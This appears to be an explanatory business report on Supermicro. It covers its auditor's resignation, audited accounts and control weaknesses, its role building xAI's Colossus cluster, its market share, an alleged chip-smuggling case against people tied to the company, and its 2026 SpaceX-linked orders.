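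The resignation of Supermicro's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), in October was more damaging than Hindenburg's report. EY, which had no bet on the shares, was carrying out its first audit of the company and had raised concerns about governance and controls in July, before Hindenburg published. In resigning, EY wrote that it could no longer rely on what managers and the board's audit committee told it, and that it did not want its name connected with the accounts. Supermicro disagreed with the decision and said it expected no restatement. The shares fell 33% on 30 October, when the resignation became public.

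EY's concerns had already led the board to set up a special committee, whose only member was Susie Giordano, a director who had joined that August. The committee examined revenue, related-party dealings, export compliance, the rehiring of former employees and financial controls, according to the National Law Review. In December 2024 it reported no evidence of fraud or misconduct by senior managers or the board, and found that the facts it examined did not support EY's conclusions. But it urged the company to replace the chief financial officer, David Weigand, "immediately" with someone who had experience at a large public company.

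There are reasons to give this clearance only moderate weight. The board had chosen the person who judged it, and EY, which had seen the company's books, never withdrew its statement. Gerut also points out that the committee reviewed 11 export transactions and found no attempt to evade the rules while, according to prosecutors, Liaw's scheme was under way. Weigand stayed until October 2026, when Mark Long, a former finance chief of Western Digital, replaced him.

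### What the audited accounts changed

Supermicro hired a new auditor, BDO, in November 2024 and filed the missing reports on 25 February 2025. Supermicro announced that Nasdaq had confirmed its compliance and closed the matter.

| Fiscal 2024 | Preliminary (August 2024) | Audited (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $14.94 billion | $14.99 billion |
| Gross margin | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| Net income | $1,208 million | $1,153 million |
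| Operating cash flow | −$2,479 million | −$2,486 million |

Sales came out slightly higher and net income $55 million, or 4.6%, lower. Accountants often use 5% of profit as a first guide to whether an error matters to investors, so Liang's forecast of no material change roughly held, though the drop was close to that threshold.

Supermicro could make this correction and still report "no restatements" because a restatement corrects accounts already filed, and it had issued the August figures only as preliminary results. The phrase applies to its earlier annual reports and the first three quarters of fiscal 2024.

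BDO accepted the accounts but gave an adverse opinion on the controls behind them, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's checks that could let a significant error go unnoticed, but it doesn't mean that such an error occurred. An auditor who distrusts the checks can test more invoices, shipments and payments directly and still conclude that the totals are right. The main practical risk is to the quarterly figures, which investors see before any full audit.

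### Controls and inquiries in 2026

The weaknesses remained on 31 March 2026, more than a year after Supermicro disclosed them. The company was improving its accounting software, introducing checklists, and adding controls over related-party transactions to its process for closing the books. It said it could not consider the weaknesses fixed until the new controls had operated for long enough and passed testing.

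The Justice Department and the SEC sent subpoenas in late 2024 for documents about Hindenburg's allegations, according to CFO Dive. No accounting charge against the company has become public. Later requests have focused on exports. The SEC has asked for records about customers, and a federal grand jury in New York issued a subpoena in June 2026. A second board investigation, which Supermicro (2026) announced in August, found no evidence that the alleged diversion of servers made earlier accounts unreliable. The government's investigations were continuing then, and in November Bloomberg reported a further smuggling inquiry by federal prosecutors in Manhattan. Supermicro said it had cooperated fully with American and Taiwanese officials.

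## Where the servers went: xAI's Colossus, cloud companies and exports

GPU servers and complete racks brought in about three-quarters of Supermicro's sales in fiscal 2024. Supermicro reports that these sales grew by $5.8 billion, or 52%, the next year, which implies about $11.2 billion in fiscal 2024. The best-known of these machines went to Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI built its Colossus training cluster in 122 days in the spring and summer of 2024.

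### Inside a Colossus rack

*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024) describes a tour of the site. It is a good source on how the machines fit together but a weaker one on how they compare with rivals, because Supermicro paid for the coverage. A confidentiality agreement prevented disclosure of details such as power draw and pump sizes, according to Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's 100,000 GPU AI cluster*.

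Each server holds eight H100 GPUs in a chassis 4U tall, half the height of a typical air-cooled model. Liquid flows through plates on the GPUs, the two CPUs and the four switch chips that connect the GPUs, CPUs and network cards. Supermicro put the switch chips on the main circuit board and designed a plate to cool them. Other makers put these chips on a separate board. Kennedy calls Supermicro's design unmatched and says rivals add liquid cooling to machines designed for air.

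A rack holds eight servers, or 64 GPUs. Pipes between the servers bring cool liquid in and take warm liquid out. At the bottom of the rack, a coolant distribution unit pumps the liquid around and passes its heat to the building's water supply, which carries the heat to chillers outside. The unit has spare pumps and power supplies, so a technician can replace a failed one while the rack keeps running. Quick-release hoses let the technician slide out part of a server without removing the whole machine.

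Fans still cool the memory, power supplies and network cards. They blow warm air out of the back of the rack through a door that works like a car radiator, with liquid running through metal fins. The door removes enough heat that the rack does not warm the room.

Each of a server's eight GPUs has its own network card with a 400-gigabit-per-second link. A ninth link serves the CPUs, bringing each server's total to 3.6 terabits per second. xAI chose Ethernet, the same basic technology as an office network, whereas many supercomputers use a specialized system called InfiniBand. The GPU network used Nvidia's cards and networking technology. Supermicro supplied more than the GPU racks, including almost every storage server Kennedy saw.

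xAI arranged the racks in groups of eight and spread them over four halls. The table gives the numbers needed for 100,000 GPUs if every rack follows this layout.

| Unit | GPUs in each | Number for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 8 | 12,500 |
| Rack | 64 | 1,563 |
| Group of eight racks | 512 | 196 |
| Data hall | 25,000 | 4 |

Musk said in June 2024 that Dell was assembling half of the racks for Colossus and Supermicro the other half. An even split would give Supermicro about 780 racks and 50,000 GPUs, but no published count confirms the final split. Liang left out Dell when he told a conference the next spring, "It took Elon and Super Micro only 122 days to finish," according to Fortune (2025).

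xAI trained Grok 3, which it released in February 2025, on Colossus. It also used the cluster for Grok 4 that July, after expanding it to about 200,000 GPUs.

### What made the build fast

Nvidia announced in October 2024 that training at Colossus began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Factory-assembled racks help explain the short interval. Supermicro's staff could mount, wire and test servers in San Jose while electricians and plumbers were still working in Memphis. If the servers had arrived unmounted, xAI would have had to do much of that work on site for thousands of servers after the building was ready.

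Because the liquid-cooled racks remove their own heat, Kennedy explains, xAI did not have to install massive air handlers. With air cooling, at four servers to a rack, 100,000 GPUs would fill 3,125 racks, twice as many as with liquid cooling, and would need more floor space and longer cables. But every liquid-cooled rack needs a water connection, and the building needs large pipes and outdoor chillers. Liquid cooling saves the most work in a building like the one xAI used, a former appliance factory with no existing cooling for computers.

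But racks can't have been the only reason for the speed, because Dell was supplying the same project on the same schedule. xAI also started with an existing building and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The GPU racks alone would draw about 125 megawatts at 80 kilowatts each, one of the figures Liang gave for AI racks in early 2024. Their power demand also jumped and dropped within milliseconds as calculations started and stopped, so xAI installed Tesla batteries to absorb the swings.

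A shortage of cooling parts limited Supermicro's shipments in the spring of 2024. According to *Super Micro Computer, Inc. Q4 FY2024 Earnings Call*, $800 million of sales slipped into July, equal to 15% of the spring quarter's sales. If a rack of 64 H100s sold for about $3 million, a rough assumption, the delay affected some 270 racks and 17,000 GPUs. A liquid-cooled rack can't ship without its pumps and hose fittings, so a shortage of these fairly cheap parts can delay it even when every GPU is in place.

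Supermicro's factories soon had spare capacity. In *Letter to Our Shareholders*, Liang put their capacity in early 2025 at 5,000 racks a month, 2,000 of them liquid-cooled. At $3 million each, the liquid-cooled racks alone would have brought in $72 billion a year, more than three times the company's sales in fiscal 2025.

### Three-quarters of the liquid-cooled market?

In September 2024 Supermicro told customers that it had shipped about 2,000 liquid-cooled AI racks, which it believed was "more than 75%" of that market for the calendar year. It gave no source for the size of the market.

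The rack count is believable because, at $3 million each, 2,000 racks would be worth $6 billion, a little under half of Supermicro's sales between January and August. About 780 of them, nearly two-fifths, may have gone to Colossus.

The percentage is much harder to accept. If 2,000 racks were 75% of the market, all other suppliers together shipped fewer than 700. That might be true of racks of Nvidia servers sold to outside customers, since most such servers were still air-cooled, but it can't be true of all liquid-cooled AI hardware, because Google had been cooling its own AI chips with liquid since 2018 and was installing them in very large numbers.

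Counting racks rather than chips also favors Supermicro. El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer that Hewlett Packard Enterprise installed at a US nuclear weapons laboratory in 2024, has about 44,000 AMD accelerators in fewer than a hundred compute racks. Supermicro's 2,000 racks could hold at most 128,000 GPUs at the Colossus density. Measured in chips, El Capitan alone would fill the quarter of the market that Supermicro left to others, if a machine built mainly for physics simulations counts as AI hardware. In his 2025 letter, Liang is more cautious, saying only that the company believes it leads the market.

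### Cloud companies and unnamed customers

CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, named Supermicro as a supplier in its 2025 share prospectus. CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1* quotes the company as saying it could offer new chips to customers "in as little as two weeks" after receiving machines from partners such as Dell and Super Micro. CoreWeave grew from about 17,000 GPUs in 2022 to 53,000 in 2023 and more than 250,000 in 2024.

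CoreWeave did not publish a breakdown of its purchases by named supplier. *Wiki/Primary documents*, a collection of extracts from company filings, quotes its annual report as saying that three unnamed suppliers accounted for 46%, 16% and 14% of purchases in 2024. Supermicro may or may not have been one of them.

Supermicro also does not name the customer that accounted for 20.0% of its fiscal 2024 sales, or about $3.0 billion. CoreWeave is a reasonable guess. It spent roughly $8.7 billion on property and equipment in 2024, so its largest supplier may have received about $4 billion that year. That would be consistent with $3.0 billion in purchases during Supermicro's overlapping fiscal year, but the supplier could equally have been Dell.

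One customer also owed Supermicro about $1.2 billion in June 2024, or 44.8% of all unpaid customer bills. Supermicro calls this customer Customer C and the large buyer Customer A. If each label refers to the same company in both of Supermicro's tables, Customer C accounted for less than 10% of the year's sales, or under $1.5 billion. It must then have made most of its purchases shortly before the year ended, since the bills were still unpaid.

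xAI would fit that pattern, except that the dates are awkward. Musk announced the start of training on 22 July 2024, and Nvidia's 19 days put the first rack in Memphis in early July, just after Supermicro's financial year closed. Supermicro records some sales when goods leave the factory, so racks shipped in late June could still have counted. That leaves xAI as a possible debtor without any document to confirm it. Musk's car company Tesla, for which Supermicro supplied servers at its Texas factory, is another candidate.

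Supermicro's dependence on a few buyers has grown since. In fiscal 2025, four customers each accounted for more than 10% of sales and together made up 55%. In October–December 2025, one unnamed customer provided 63% of revenue, according to Briefly's *Supermicro has dodged drama and delivered datacenters*. That was about $8 billion, more than Supermicro's total sales in fiscal 2023.

### Supermicro's share of new AI computing

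To gauge Supermicro's importance without relying on its marketing, the table compares Nvidia's published revenue with Supermicro's estimated purchases from its main supplier, presumably Nvidia. The Nvidia totals are approximate because its quarters end a month later than Supermicro's.

| Supermicro's fiscal year | Purchases from main supplier | Nvidia's data center revenue | Supermicro's share |
|---|---|---|---|
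| 2024 | $10 billion | $76 billion | 13% |
| 2025 | $12 billion | $142 billion | 9% |

Supermicro's share therefore fell just after the company became famous. The fiscal 2024 figure is also a little high, because some parts were still in stock that June. The company's own statements suggest a similar range. In October 2024 it said it was shipping more than 100,000 GPUs a quarter in liquid-cooled racks. At about $30,000 each, those GPUs would be worth $3 billion, a tenth of Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter.

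Supermicro's share of all new AI computing was lower still, since Google, Amazon and AMD also supplied AI chips. A reasonable estimate for 2024 is 7% to 12%.

Most of the other large clusters had little visible connection to Supermicro. In March 2024, Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, built around a server it had designed itself. Google trained its Gemini models on its own chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought about 485,000 GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper family, which includes the H100. That is nearly ten times the number in Supermicro's half of Colossus. Microsoft may have used some Supermicro machines indirectly, because it was CoreWeave's largest customer.

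Even a 10% share overstates what Supermicro added. TSMC's packaging capacity limited the supply of H100s, and Nvidia would have sold the boards to another server maker if Supermicro had not taken them. Supermicro could, however, get scarce GPUs running weeks or months sooner. That could matter much more than the share suggests for xAI, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google.

### Exports and the smuggling case

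In October 2022 the United States began requiring a license to sell China the most advanced American AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, or computers containing them. A year later it added slower versions that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market and extended the requirement to several dozen other countries, including some in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A Supermicro server with eight H100s therefore needs a license wherever the chips do.

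Supermicro's sales in Asia rose from $1.05 billion to $2.91 billion in fiscal 2024, after the first rules took effect. The company names Singapore and Taiwan among the main sources of its growth outside the United States, and the rules allowed ordinary sales to both. Asian demand for GPU servers was rising anyway, so the increase is not evidence of smuggling. Regional sales figures can't rule smuggling out, however, because they don't show where a server goes after the first sale.

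In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people tied to Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle servers containing AI chips to China: co-founder Wally Liaw, then a board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors value the alleged scheme at about $2.5 billion and say it was already under way in late 2024. Liaw resigned from the board and pleaded not guilty. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, and Chang remains at large.

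Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. An internal inquiry that ended in August 2026 cleared the company itself, along with the senior executives still in office. The company fired several employees for breaking its policies. It had also helped Taiwanese authorities with a separate case in May, in which they arrested three people accused of trying to divert servers to China. Supermicro has an older conviction of its own, having pleaded guilty in 2006 to violating the US embargo on Iran and paid a $150,000 fine. (Hindenburg's 2024 allegations about exports concerned Russia.)

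The alleged $2.5 billion equals about 11% of Supermicro's sales in fiscal 2025, though the scheme may have run across more than one year. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-GPU server, that sum would buy 5,000 to 8,000 servers with roughly 40,000 to 67,000 GPUs, about as many as Supermicro supplied to Colossus.

Judging by this case, server makers matter more to export control than their thin profit margins suggest. Nvidia can legally sell a board to a company in California without knowing where the finished server will end up. The server maker deals with the buyer and often ships, installs and repairs the machine, so it is better placed to notice when a customer's story doesn't match its equipment. But it loses a sale whenever it turns a buyer away. If the charges against Liaw are true, a company's own checks are a weak safeguard when the person evading them is one of its directors, and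 regulators would need their own way to confirm the location of large shipments.

### The SpaceX orders

Supermicro's link with Musk's companies has lasted well beyond Colossus. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI and its Memphis cluster in February 2026. That July, Supermicro said it had taken more than $60 billion of new orders in April–June (Babu, 2026, *Super Micro sees strong margins, books $60 billion in orders; shares jump*). Babu does not name the buyers, but Hsiao (2026), in *Supermicro's record US$60 billion orders, tied to SpaceX, overshadow soft revenue*, connects the orders to SpaceX and describes it as the leader of a new class of cloud buyers.

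SpaceX can't account for all of the $60 billion. In June, Supermicro reported orders of about $39 billion from more than 20 customers, according to The Next Web's *Supermicro plans to raise $7 billion to fulfill $39 billion*. Those orders arrived within the same quarter, so the $60 billion probably includes them. How much of the rest came from SpaceX is unknown.

SpaceX's plans are certainly large enough to include orders of this size. Musk aims to add 6 to 8 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2027, which would cost about $50 billion a gigawatt, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026). Even the low end would cost $300 billion, five times Supermicro's new orders from all customers, and need nearly fifty times the power of the first Colossus GPU racks.

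Orders are not yet sales, and some of Supermicro's are not firm, according to the company's own fine print, cited in Webull's *Record Orders, Soft Revenue*. But deliveries have picked up sharply since July. Supermicro expects sales of $19.5 billion to $21.5 billion in October–December 2026, according to secwatch.observer. At that pace, it would take about nine months to fill $60 billion of orders.
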